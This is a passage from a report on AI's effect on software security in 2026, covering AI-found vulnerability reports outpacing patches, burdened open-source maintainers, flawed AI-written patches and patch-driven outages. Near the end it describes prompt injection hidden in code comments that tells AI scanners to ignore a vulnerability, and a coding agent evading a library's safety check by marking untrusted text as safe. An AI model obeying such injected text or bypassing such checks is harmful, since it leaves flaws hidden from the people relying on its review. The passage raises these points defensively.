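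Even a higher rate among vulnerable repositories wouldn't prove that AI caused the flaws. A large repository has more places for both emoji and bugs. Beginners may also rely on AI more than experienced developers do, and might have made the same mistakes without it. Researchers would need to compare servers of similar size and age, written by developers with similar experience.

AI can increase the total number of flaws without making each line of code worse, because people produce more code. Oliveira and Fiser counted nearly six times as many AI bot operations on GitHub in October 2025 as in January. If AI-written code had half as many flaws per line but people produced three times as much code, the total would still rise by half. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools increase both security debt (security work that developers put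 off) and the work of keeping components up to date.

### Reports are outrunning repairs

AI bug-finding has improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. TrendAI's researchers could confirm only about one in 25 findings from older models, although they applied a stricter test.

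Repairs have been much slower. A mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as it stood in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every patch it learned of. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. Some of these had been reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling anyone.

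Others may not have been vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list after almost five months and counted 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The patch count on Anthropic's dashboard was also about twice the number on the list. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that outsiders couldn't check the data.

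Maintainers and outside reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview and accepted one as a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, stopped its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after many reports of made-up flaws. The reports later became much better but remained numerous. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. Few include a fix, but fixing a flaw is usually quick once someone has confirmed it. Much of the work for curl is therefore in deciding whether a report is right.

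Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions were hitting large projects hardest and that their maintainers' main concern was burnout (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). One response is to check findings before maintainers see them. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Such checking moves much of the work from volunteers to companies that can pay for it.

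### Who makes the repairs

Companies have fixed their own code faster than open-source projects have. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The scanning service's customers had also chosen to look for flaws, so they may be more careful than most companies.

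This is roughly what the economic explanation predicts. It also means cheaper reviews could help without any change in the law. In the earlier worked example, a $400,000 review saved the vendor only $160,000. If AI cut the full cost of the review, including the delay to the launch, to $100,000, the vendor would gain by doing it.

But nobody gains in this way from repairing an abandoned MCP server, and the European laws mostly exempt volunteers who publish one. A cheap scanner might make such a server more dangerous, because attackers can use the scanner too. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues for paying the people who maintain open-source software. Money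 would give them time to assess reports, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to adopt an abandoned project.

AI could also write the fixes, but it often gets them wrong. In research by the password manager company 1Password, which Forrester (2026) summarises, only 26% of patches written by language models removed the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behaviour. More than half left a way to exploit the flaw, added a new one, or both. Another 20% stopped the attack but changed the program's behaviour. A maintainer therefore has to review the patch as well as the report.

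A correct patch may still not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers added to a project's main code but not to the released versions people were using. AI makes these gaps easy to find, which helps both maintainers and attackers.

### The outages of November 2026

Companies that patch quickly also risk outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (Reuters, published in The Straits Times, 2026). A security executive said in the story that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

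That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and others. The NSA outage is the clearest case of a problem caused by patching. The director of national intelligence said some systems had failed to restart properly after patches for serious PHP flaws that AI had recently helped find. I-100's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives other causes for most of the rest. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network change it had begun in the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and several of the companies said they had no evidence the outages were connected.

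AI-found flaws probably contributed to some of the disruption but don't explain the whole series. Organisations could reduce the risk by being more selective about which patches they treat as emergencies. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026, only 1,363 were known to have been exploited. Some of the others will turn out to be dangerous, but few organisations can treat every patch as urgent.

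### Agent products and safe libraries

The flaws that AI finds most reliably aren't the most common ones in agent products. Czarniak explains that an AI agent does well when a crash proves it has found a bug, as with many memory-safety bugs in browsers and operating systems. Most agent products are written in memory-safe languages, which makes these bugs less common. Like older scanners, bug-finding agents do less well with permission mistakes, which made up 30% of the OpenClaw advisories in Zhang's study. Path traversal is easier to test for automatically, as ToFu did.

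AI scanners are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker can hide text in a code comment that tells an AI agent to ignore a vulnerability, so Czarniak advises security teams to treat even their own code as untrusted input when an agent reads it.

Safe libraries help prevent new flaws, and they should help coding agents as much as people. If a database function accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`, an agent that pastes input into a query gets the same error as a human programmer and can rewrite the query immediately. Nobody has to find the flaw later, judge a report about it or install an emergency patch. Since Bai's agents often kept existing unsafe calls, replacing those calls should also give future agents a better example to follow.

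An agent could instead remove the error by bypassing the library's safety check, for instance by marking untrusted text as safe. Companies could apply Google's expert-approval rule to coding agents, so reviewers would only have to read the few changes that need an exemption.
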